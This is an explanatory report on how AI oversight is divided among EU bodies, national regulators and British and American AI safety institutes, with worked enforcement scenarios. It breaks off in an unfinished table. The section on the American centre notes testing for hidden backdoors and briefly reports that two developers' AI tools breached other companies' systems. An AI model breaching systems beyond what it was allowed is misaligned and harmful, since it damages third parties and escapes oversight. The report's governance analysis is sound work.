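# How AI oversight is divided among coordinating boards, national committees and safety institutes

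## Why several bodies share the oversight of AI

AI oversight is what governments do to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It includes writing national strategies, making and enforcing rules, and testing AI models for dangerous abilities. In most places, several public bodies share it. The European Union and South Korea, which both have a general AI law, are clear examples. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026.

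Some of this division is deliberate, but much of it predates AI laws. Data protection authorities, labour inspectorates and product safety inspectors already had duties that applied to AI, and they kept those duties after legislatures passed laws about it.

### Six functions and who performs them

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) describes four roles that a new AI institution could take. A coordinator helps other bodies share information and align their efforts, an analyser gathers evidence and looks for gaps, a developer turns evidence into policy proposals, and an investigator checks whether companies and governments obey the rules. Governments also need somebody to set the overall direction, and since 2023 several have created institutes that test AI models. These two tasks bring the number of functions to six.

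| Function | Body that usually performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting strategy | A committee under the head of government, or a ministry | South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, under the president |
| Making rules | Parliament for the law itself, a ministry or other executive body for the details | The European Commission, the EU's executive |
| Enforcing rules | An inspectorate or regulator | The national authorities that check AI products on sale in the EU |
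| Testing models | An AI safety institute | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Analysing policy | A research service or policy centre | The European Parliament's Think Tank |
| Advising | An expert council, or a board of representatives | The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), with one member per EU state |

One body often performs several of these functions. The European Commission, for example, did the preparatory research for the AI Act and then drafted it. Stix would have preferred a more independent drafter, so that proposals are "not only wanted but also needed". She had a similar worry about analysis, because whoever commissions a study also frames its question and can unintentionally narrow the answer.

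One reason to assign testing to a separate body is access to sensitive information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares public policy, noted in 2024 that some evaluations touch on national security and that only government bodies with such access may be able to run them.

Governments must also decide which body should carry out each function. Perset, in an overview of national AI policies for the OECD, found that governments either give the job to an existing ministry, create a new body, or set up an expert advisory group. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, weighed the options for enforcement. A new agency can hire people with the right skills, but it takes a long time to set up and may know little about banking or medicine. An existing regulator knows its sector, but it may consider AI only in relation to that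 sector, and rival regulators may fight over the mandate. They favoured a compromise, a "competence centre" of lawyers and computer scientists inside an existing authority, though they acknowledged it could struggle to recruit technical staff.

### Powers to bind, duties to consult, powers to recommend

A body has binding power when others must obey its decisions or face a penalty. A body with a duty to consult must ask someone else before it acts, but still makes the decision itself. A body with a power to recommend gives advice that the recipient is free to ignore. The AI Board, for instance, advises and coordinates but cannot fine a company.

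Actual statutes contain many intermediate steps. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a long study of United States federal agencies, arranged them by how heavily they burden the agency that decides:

- **Permission to consult.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when a company applies to register a pesticide. This changes little, because agencies can usually talk to each other anyway.
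- **A duty to consult.** Federal agencies must consult the wildlife agencies before major projects that could threaten a protected species.
- **A duty to answer in public.** Before the EPA issues pesticide regulations, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their opinions. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response.
- **A default position.** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must ask other agencies for recommendations before it licenses a hydropower project. It may reject one only if it finds that following it would conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons.
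- **A duty to obtain agreement.** The Interior Department cannot issue regulations on coal mining waste unless the EPA concurs, which gives the EPA a veto.

Advice that is not legally binding can still bind in practice, depending on what happens to a body that ignores it. The wildlife agencies, for example, formally give only an opinion, but an agency that disregards it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the opinion can work as a veto.

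### One hiring tool, four claims

Suppose a small software firm in the EU sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform many kinds of task. A bank buys the tool, and a rejected candidate suspects that the tool marks down older people.

The data protection authority has a claim to oversight because applications contain personal data. The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law in place, so the firm and the bank must comply with both.

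Labour and equality law also apply, so an employer may not discriminate by age, whatever software it uses. The bodies that enforce these rights can demand information under their own laws and can also ask for documents that the AI Act obliges companies to keep. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the AI Act in July 2026, requests for these documents go to the responsible market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market. That authority must answer without undue delay.

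Hiring software comes under product safety because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, the AI Act is part of the EU's general system of product law. That system covers over 70 regulations and directives on goods from toys to pressure vessels, and the Act takes its basic terms, such as "provider" and "placing on the market", from it. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm will have to assess its tool against the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database before selling it. The market surveillance authority can order changes, withdraw the tool or impose a fine. These high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027; until then the candidate has to rely mainly on data protection and equality law.

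The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model underlying the hiring tool, because under the Act it alone supervises general-purpose models. If the software firm and the model's developer belonged to the same corporate group, the AI Office would in most cases supervise the hiring tool as well. The bank, as an outside user, would stay under national supervision.

The candidate's unfair ranking could have several causes. The model may have learned a bias in training, the software firm may have written poor instructions for it, or the bank may have chosen a filter that penalises long careers. The AI Office can examine the model and the national authority can examine the tool, but neither has all the relevant information at the start.

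Even specialists find it hard to describe where violations should be reported. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) warns of "unclear reporting pathways" when one system breaks several laws, and offers a simple list that sends violations of the AI Act to the AI Office and violations of data protection law to the data protection authorities. The list is wrong for this hiring tool, because national market surveillance authorities generally enforce the high-risk rules, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

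### How coordination fails

Five problems recur when bodies share a field.

**Duplication** means that two bodies do the same work or that a company must answer the same questions twice. In the United States, both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law. Freeman and Rossi doubt that this overlap is pure waste, because the Justice Department can pursue criminal penalties, while the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct.

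**Gaps** are the opposite case, in which no regulator is responsible for something. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several American regulators each watched one part of the financial sector, but some nonbank institutions escaped regulation and no regulator was responsible for risks to the system as a whole.

**Conflicting decisions** leave a company unable to comply with every authority. For example, one authority might tell the maker of the hiring tool to keep detailed records of each ranking, while another might tell it to delete them.

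When many bodies share a task, **unclear responsibility** makes it hard to know whom to blame. Each can take credit for success and point to the others after a failure, and some may stop trying. Fifteen federal agencies, for example, have had a part in American food safety.

**Slow transfer of information** means the body able to act learns the facts too late or only in part. In the hiring case, a national inspector may need details about the model that only the AI Office can obtain.

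European lawmakers raised the same worries in the preamble to the 2026 Digital Omnibus, which asked the Commission and national authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

### Four remedies, and why merging is rarely one of them

A *lead agency* takes charge of a case and gathers the views of the others. Naming one may not be enough, as happened with power lines on American federal land. Builders needed permits from many agencies, and in 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate them. The department signed an agreement with eight other agencies in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 nine agencies signed a new agreement that set timelines, provided for one shared record, and gave the lead to the departments that manage the land, or to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for other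 projects. An office that advises the president took part in the negotiations, which Freeman and Rossi take as a sign of strong White House interest that may improve the new agreement's chances. Courts generally cannot enforce such agreements, and an unhappy agency can block one by refusing to cooperate.

A *coordinating board* brings the bodies together as equals. It can pool knowledge and agree on common interpretations. According to Stix, however, a board with more members takes longer to agree before anybody acts, and members with more resources can sway the common position in their favour. Some boards can also settle disputes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators, and authorized it to resolve disputes that the agencies cannot settle themselves.

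*Central command* puts one office above the rest. In the United States, a unit in the president's budget office reviews important draft regulations and circulates them to other agencies for comment. This works best on agencies whose heads the president can dismiss, and less well on independent regulators, which were often created to keep decisions at a distance from politics.

*Formal information duties* set out who must tell whom, and by when. Under the Digital Omnibus, national authorities can ask the AI Office to act on an AI system that only the Office may supervise. The Office should reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it will not. However, authorities that enforce both the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

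Freeman and Rossi give three reasons why governments do not simply merge the bodies. Legislatures seldom agree to a merger, because existing agencies have defenders. An American president cannot reorganise the government on a large scale without Congress. And a merger may only move the problem inside the merged agency. For example, the Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but disputes over drug enforcement continued.

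### The case for overlap

Overlap also has defenders, whose simplest argument is that one agency may catch what another misses. For example, a Coast Guard inspection may find a fault on an offshore rig that the agency overseeing drilling overlooked. Two agencies also bring different knowledge. When the EPA and the federal road safety agency wrote joint rules for car emissions and fuel economy, they formed shared technical teams. The road safety agency revised parts of its model in light of the EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model.

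Another argument for sharing oversight is that it makes "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be checking, more difficult. With two regulators, a company has to win over both. This protection disappears where every agency has a veto, because the company then needs only one of them to block a decision.

Shared authority can also be a political compromise. Freeman and Rossi borrow a model in which the president and the two chambers of Congress each want a different balance between clean air and protection for established carmakers. An environmental agency acting alone would set rules too strict for some of them, and a transport agency acting alone would set rules too lax for others. Giving both agencies a say can produce a result that all three prefer to doing nothing. The model explains why lawmakers might choose shared authority, but it does not show that the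 agencies will settle on that result.

They conclude that governments should usually keep the separate bodies and invest in coordination. They rely more on examples and reasoning than on measured results, and they accept that better decisions are not guaranteed. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, objects that when a statute compels agencies to coordinate, it may blur the line of responsibility to the president and make the agencies harder to control. Compulsion is not always necessary, since most joint policymaking by American agencies is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*.

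### Federal states, unitary states and the EU

All of these American examples concern agencies of one national government. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises on procedure, based a recommendation on Freeman and Rossi's study. The draft recommendation, *Improving Agency Coordination* (2012), sets aside problems between federal and state governments. Those problems are harder, because there may be no central authority to direct both.

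In a unitary state, such as France or South Korea, the central government holds final authority over regional and local government. It can delegate tasks to them and take those tasks back. In a federal state, such as Germany or the United States, the constitution reserves some powers to the regions, so the central government cannot simply instruct them. It has to persuade them, pay them, or pass a law in an area where the constitution lets national law prevail.

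The EU falls between a single state and an alliance. Its powers are those that the member states have granted by treaty, and a member may leave, so it lacks the final authority over them that Paris has over a French region. Yet it is more than an alliance, since an EU regulation applies directly to companies and authorities in every member state. It also relies on others to carry out its laws more than most federations do. The Commission has few inspectors of its own and depends largely on national ones, whom it cannot direct as a minister directs a department. If a member state fails to apply the law, the Commission can take it to court, but this is slow.

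Novelli and colleagues describe the result as a multilevel administration, in which the same officials work for a national agency and also sit in European networks. Some of those agencies are in federal countries, which adds another level. If the bank with the hiring tool were in Germany, its data protection authority would normally be that of a single German state, while the AI Office in Brussels would still oversee the underlying model.

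## How the EU divided powers between the AI Office, the AI Board and national authorities, 2021 to 2024

Like the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on dozens of national regulators to enforce it. They have done so since May 2018, and their successes and delays influenced the debate over who should enforce the rules on AI.

### The precedent of data protection law

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main European office. Meta, Google and several other American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases.

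The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. The board's members, who are the heads of the national authorities, decide by a two-thirds majority, normally within one or two months. The lead authority must follow their decision.

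Most of the delay comes earlier, because the GDPR set no fixed deadline for the investigation or the draft. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority announced its final decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. The authority had accepted Meta's main legal argument, but the board overruled it. This case may not be typical, but EU lawmakers thought the problem general enough to adopt a separate regulation in 2025 with deadlines for cross-border investigations.

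In May 2023, the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It had not proposed a fine, but the board instructed it to impose one. Novelli and colleagues call the board's power to settle such disputes a critical mechanism and regret that the AI Act has no equivalent.

The AI Act follows EU product safety law. In general, any national authority can act against an AI system on its own market without waiting for a lead authority, wherever the company is based. But the AI Board cannot overrule a national authority that gets a case wrong.

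### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) would have made the Commission chair of the AI Board, whose task was to advise the Commission. The Commission would also have called the Board's meetings and written the agenda, and the Board would have needed its consent to adopt rules of procedure.

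In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to this arrangement in a joint opinion. They thought it gave the Commission too dominant a role and asked for a more autonomous AI Board.

National governments also wanted a more independent Board. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, circulated a compromise text. This text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), moved the Board's chair to a member state, with the stated aim of giving it more autonomy and a stronger role. It also added eight independent experts to the Board, two each from small firms, large firms, universities and civil society.

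| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council compromise, May 2022 | AI Act, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Board | The Commission | A member state's representative | A member state's representative |
| Members | Heads of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor | One representative per member state and eight independent experts | One representative per member state |
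| Commission's vote | It chairs the Board | None | None |
| Majority for the rules of procedure | Simple, with the Commission's consent | Two-thirds of the states' representatives | Two-thirds of the states' representatives |
| Whom the Board advises | The Commission | The Commission and the member states | The Commission and the member states |
| Time for the Commission to settle a dispute over a national ban | Nine months | Nine months, or 60 days for prohibited practices | Six months, or 60 days for prohibited practices |

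Negotiators dropped the eight experts. The 2024 Act instead has a separate advisory forum for much the same groups, and a scientific panel for independent specialists. Gross (2021), in *Proposal for AI Act*, a slide presentation to national delegations, noted that the Commission already intended to create an expert group, even though its proposal did not mention one.

The 2021 proposal had no AI Office and no separate rules for general-purpose models. It dealt with AI systems for particular uses, which national authorities would supervise. The final Act has rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission enforces them. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, about five months before the EU adopted the Act. During the negotiations, the Commission gained direct power over the companies that develop the models, and the member states gained control of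 the AI Board, which has an advisory role.

### The AI Office

Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the AI Office, and member states to support the Office's work. The 2024 version had only two paragraphs, one for each duty, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII* shows. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 added a third paragraph, which entitles the Office to "adequate resources", according to the copy published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's normal budget process still determines the amount. By May 2026 the Office had more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

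The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, with no legal existence of its own, and references to the Office in the text mean the Commission. Novelli and colleagues therefore describe the Office as preparing decisions that the Commission takes. This makes little practical difference to companies, because the decisions bind them either way. It matters more for the Office's independence, because the Commission's political leadership is responsible for every formal act.

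The Commission can, through the Office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes and impose fines. It can also classify a model as posing "systemic risk", which adds duties for the developer to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

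A developer can contest the classification. Novelli and colleagues expected most challenges to come from companies with models below the threshold, and thought some might reach the EU's Court of Justice. They saw the right to object as a necessary check on the Commission, but warned that rich companies could use it to delay the stricter rules.

In 2024, the Office had much less power over most AI systems than over AI models. It could write guidance, provide templates and help national authorities work together, but it could not order them to open a case. The 2026 amendments also gave it direct supervision of some systems.

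### The AI Board

Each member state appoints one representative to the Board for three years and can renew the appointment once. The European Commission's *Article 65* requires the representative to have enough authority to coordinate the country's AI regulators and collect information from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply many EU market rules without being members, also send observers.

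The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. These rules set out how the Board chooses its chair, how long the chair serves and how members vote on other matters. The AI Office attends without a vote but acts as secretariat, calling meetings when the chair asks and preparing the agenda. That role gives the Commission some influence over a body it no longer chairs.

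The Board must have two standing sub-groups. In one, market surveillance authorities discuss inspections and enforcement. In the other, notifying authorities discuss notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The Board can create further groups and has set up one on technical standards and another on medical devices.

*Article 66*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the AI Board's mandate, lists fifteen tasks, all of which involve advice, coordination or support. The Board can make binding decisions only about its own organisation. It can issue opinions without a request, which the 2021 proposal did not expressly allow. It can also support joint inspections, but only if the national authorities concerned agree.

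Some of the Board's advice is nevertheless hard for the Commission to ignore. The Commission must consult the Board on the size of the scientific panel and on changes to the public database of high-risk systems. When it writes guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It can still decide otherwise, but it would need a good explanation.

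The Board can also give voluntary rules political backing. In August 2025, it and the Commission confirmed that a code of practice for general-purpose models was an adequate way for developers to show that they complied with the Act. The Commission lists this assessment among the documents the Board has endorsed.

Member states have more power outside the Board. The Act lets the Commission set certain details through "implementing acts", and for many of these a committee of national representatives votes on the draft. If a large enough majority opposes the draft, the Commission normally cannot adopt it. Officials from the same ministry may sit on both the Board and the committee, but they can block the Commission only in the committee.

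### The advisory forum

The forum gives companies, universities and civil society a formal way to advise the Commission and the Board. The Commission appoints the forum's members for two years and can extend their terms by up to four. The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and large firms.

Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The standards bodies matter because a company that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements.

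The forum elects two co-chairs, writes its own rules and meets at least twice a year. Under Article 67, it prepares non-binding opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission. It must also publish an annual report on its activities.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission chooses the scientific panel's members for their expertise in AI. They must be independent of AI companies, publish a declaration of interests and refuse instructions from anyone. They advise the AI Office on how to test general-purpose models and on which models pose systemic risk.

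The panel's most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the experts can do this when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

After informing the Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel cannot demand documents, restrict a model or fine anyone. Its alert still creates a formal record, so the Commission would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it. The Board gives the Commission its opinion on alerts, and member states can send their own views to the Board.

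Article 69 also lets member states call on the panel's experts, though they may have to pay fees. This could help smaller countries that cannot afford many specialists. The Commission must make sure national authorities get access to the experts in time.

### A dangerous system crosses borders

A hypothetical case shows how these bodies would work together. Suppose that in December 2027, just after the high-risk duties start to apply, a Finnish company begins to sell software that ranks emergency calls for fire brigades. It finds customers in Finland, Spain and Portugal. The Act classes this as a high-risk use. (A system already on sale before the duties began would generally be exempt until its maker changed it significantly. Novelli and colleagues criticise this exemption because it favours established companies over newcomers.)

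In January 2028 the software places a Portuguese caller with a strong regional accent too far down the queue, and the caller dies. The company learns of the death on 10 January. It must report to the Portuguese market surveillance authority as soon as it suspects a link between the software and the death, and no later than 20 January, because the limit for a death is ten days. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

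If the report arrives on 20 January, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately. Both requirements come from Article 73, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

The authority now evaluates the software. Article 74 entitles it to the company's documents and the data the company used to train and test the software. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found the other evidence insufficient. Since the software may discriminate against people with certain accents, the authority must also inform Portugal's equality regulators and cooperate with them. If the authority cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside the software, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply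 what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Suppose the authority finishes its evaluation on 1 March and finds that the software breaks the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the software. The authority sets the deadline but cannot allow more than 15 working days, so the company has until 22 March at the latest. Because the software is also on sale elsewhere, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. The company must correct the fault wherever in the EU it has sold the software.

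The company disputes the finding and does nothing. On 3 April the Portuguese authority bans the software and notifies the Commission and the other member states the same day. Its notice must describe the software, the alleged breach, the risk, the ban and the company's arguments. The ban applies only in Portugal for now.

The other national authorities and the Commission have three months, until 3 July, to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified, and the authorities in Finland and Spain must also act against the software without undue delay. An authority therefore cannot delay the others by failing to reply.

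In this case the Finnish authority objects on the last day, because its own tests found no fault. Under *Article 81*, the European Commission must now consult the Portuguese authority and the company, evaluate the ban and decide whether it is justified. It has until 3 October, six months after the original notice. Because the Finnish objection came halfway through that period, the Commission has only three months left.

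If the Commission upholds Portugal's ban, every member state must restrict the software; otherwise, Portugal must lift the ban. The scientific panel can help the AI Office examine the evidence. The AI Board has no vote on the decision, even if all its members support Portugal.

The procedure is faster when an authority alleges a practice that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Other authorities then have 30 days to object, and the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notice. For products such as toys or machinery, authorities use the procedures in existing safety laws if those offer equivalent protection.

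Under the GDPR, the Finnish authority would probably have led this case, and Portugal would have had to wait for its draft, except in an emergency. Under the AI Act, Portugal can protect its own callers before settling any disagreement with other authorities. But the Act sets no deadline for Portugal's evaluation, which corresponds to the stage that caused most of the delay in the Irish cases. Since the high-risk duties do not apply yet, no authority has tested the Act's deadlines in a dispute over those duties.

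### Joint investigations

If Portugal and Spain both suspect the software from the start, they can investigate it together. Article 74 lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations, and the scientific panel can supply expertise.

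A joint investigation could save the authorities from testing the same software twice, and they might settle their disagreements before anyone imposes a ban. But participation is voluntary, so the Finnish authority could decline, and neither the Board nor the AI Office could use this procedure to compel it.

### What Novelli and colleagues wanted to change

Their 2024 article, published seven weeks after the Act entered into force, accepts the Act's basic structure but finds it too complicated in some places and too weak in others. They begin with the independence of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. That department's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources, and neither the Act nor the decision that created the Office explained how much freedom it would have. They also contrast the Act's detailed staffing requirements for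 national authorities with its lack of provisions on the Office's staff. The resources clause of 2026 partly addresses this complaint but sets no requirements for expertise.

They also worried about secrecy, because the Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests. Outsiders may therefore not learn how the Office shaped a decision or which experts it consulted. A company or campaign group would then have less information for challenging the decision.

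They suggest turning the Office into an agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency. It would be further from daily politics and could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal. They also discuss several objections to this idea:

- An agency might drift away from the Commission's policy. The authors reply that EU agencies tend to keep close ties with their "parent" department, and that the Commission could keep staff of its own to watch over the agency's work.
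- It might become isolated from other EU bodies, or reduce its workload by claiming that only "pure AI" falls within its remit.
- It might lack democratic legitimacy. Regular reviews by the Commission could reduce this risk, in their view.

The first reply would duplicate work in a system that they already consider too complicated. The Medicines Agency is also an awkward model, because it assesses new medicines but the Commission authorises their sale across the EU. EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency, so an independent AI Office might still end up advising the Commission.

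Their second proposal is to merge the advisory forum with the scientific panel. They see too little difference between the two and point out that the panel's advice reaches the Board mostly through the AI Office, which has no vote there. A merged body could combine technical knowledge with the views of companies and the public. If a merger proved impossible, the two could at least publish a joint annual report.

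This proposal is less convincing, because the Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI companies, while the paper itself describes the forum as a kind of institutionalised lobbying. If both groups sat on one body, a company's representative might help draft a warning about that company's model. The subcommittees the paper suggests could keep the two groups apart, but they would also restore much of the present separation. It would be simpler to let the panel report directly to the Board.

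Third, they want better coordination between AI regulators and the EU's many other agencies, because they expect conflicts between the bodies that enforce the AI Act and those responsible for privacy, medicines, banking or cybersecurity. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT and its counterparts in other countries did not. In the same way, the AI Office might welcome a new medical system because it benefits patients, while data protection authorities object to how it handles their records.

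They propose either strengthening the existing network of EU agencies or creating an "AI Coordination Hub" where all the relevant bodies would make decisions together. They don't say what would happen if the members disagreed. Without a voting rule or a final decision-maker, the hub might add another meeting for the same officials without settling their disagreements.

The paper also warns of weak points at national level. Countries that spend little on their authorities may investigate slowly, which would harm the public and small companies waiting for an answer. Notified bodies are paid by the companies whose systems they check, so they have a reason to be lenient, and a company might look for the country with the most lenient body. The paper suggests a unit inside the AI Office to study what works and what fails across all these bodies and to spread good practice.

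They were also concerned about whether people harmed by an AI system could complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the final Act gives them that right, but the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to go to court when an authority fails to deal with a complaint.

### Should the Board be able to overrule national authorities?

Their most serious criticism is that the Board has no binding power. If one country reads the Act in an unusual way, the Board can only advise it to reconsider. They are particularly concerned about facial recognition and similar surveillance in public places, which the Act restricts. A government that is weakening its own democracy could interpret these limits loosely and use the technology against peaceful protesters.

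There are two arguments for leaving the Board as it is. The Commission must already settle disputes over national bans within fixed deadlines. Giving this task to the Board would also mean finding a majority among 27 members, and Stix warns that larger boards take longer to agree.

The AI Board's membership would also be a problem if the Board could overrule national authorities. Member states appoint its representatives, who may come from ministries, so governments would gain a way to interfere with regulators that the Act requires to work independently. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board includes the heads of data protection authorities, which the GDPR requires to be independent. The 2021 proposal would have created an AI Board of regulators, which would have been better suited to judging cases, but the Commission would have chaired it.

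Novelli and colleagues argue against merging the Board with the AI Office because member states need a forum of their own and because advising is different from carrying out binding decisions. These are reasons to keep the Board separate, but they do not settle whether it should have more power.

The Commission's role in settling disputes does not fully answer the concern about surveillance. In the emergency call case, the Commission could step in because Portugal had issued a ban. If a national authority tolerates illegal facial recognition by its own police, other countries have no ban to object to. The authorities in Portugal or Finland could act on their own territory, but this would not help protesters elsewhere. The Commission could then only take the member state to court, which is slow.

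## What AI safety institutes do and how they relate to regulators, 2023 to 2026

An AI safety institute is a public body that researches the risks of AI and tests advanced models, often before their release. It normally needs the developer's agreement to test a model. It usually cannot demand documents or ban software, whereas the Portuguese authority could do both in the emergency call case. Britain and the United States founded the first two institutes in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

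### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it lacks the legal independence of a regulator such as Britain's data protection authority.

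In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and to leave bias and free speech to others. The institute kept the initials AISI and continued testing models.

AISI has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In October 2026, AISI, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly announced new protections against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The following month, AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from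 AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### The American centre

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the institute had to rely on voluntary agreements.

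In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. A few days before the announcement, Lutnick had argued that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but said "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

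The centre changed its name again in the second half of 2026, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Under the current mandate, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and examines foreign models for hidden backdoors. It must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an odd duty for a neutral tester because its findings could support such regulation.

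The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year loan, and put British funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

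Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days as director. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done both jobs. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

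### A rival tester inside the US government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave much of the testing of models' hacking abilities to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also does not mention the centre, although the agencies designing the process must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST.

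Officials finished designing the voluntary tests by early August, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House had still not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

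The centre also became less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in its models.

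The pause was only partial. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, and NIST has since issued the centre's guidance on testing and incident response. But the public can no longer count on seeing what the centre finds in American models.

### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Other governments built smaller institutes and attached them to different kinds of host.

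| Country | Founded | Host | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | Tests of advanced models, research on safeguards |
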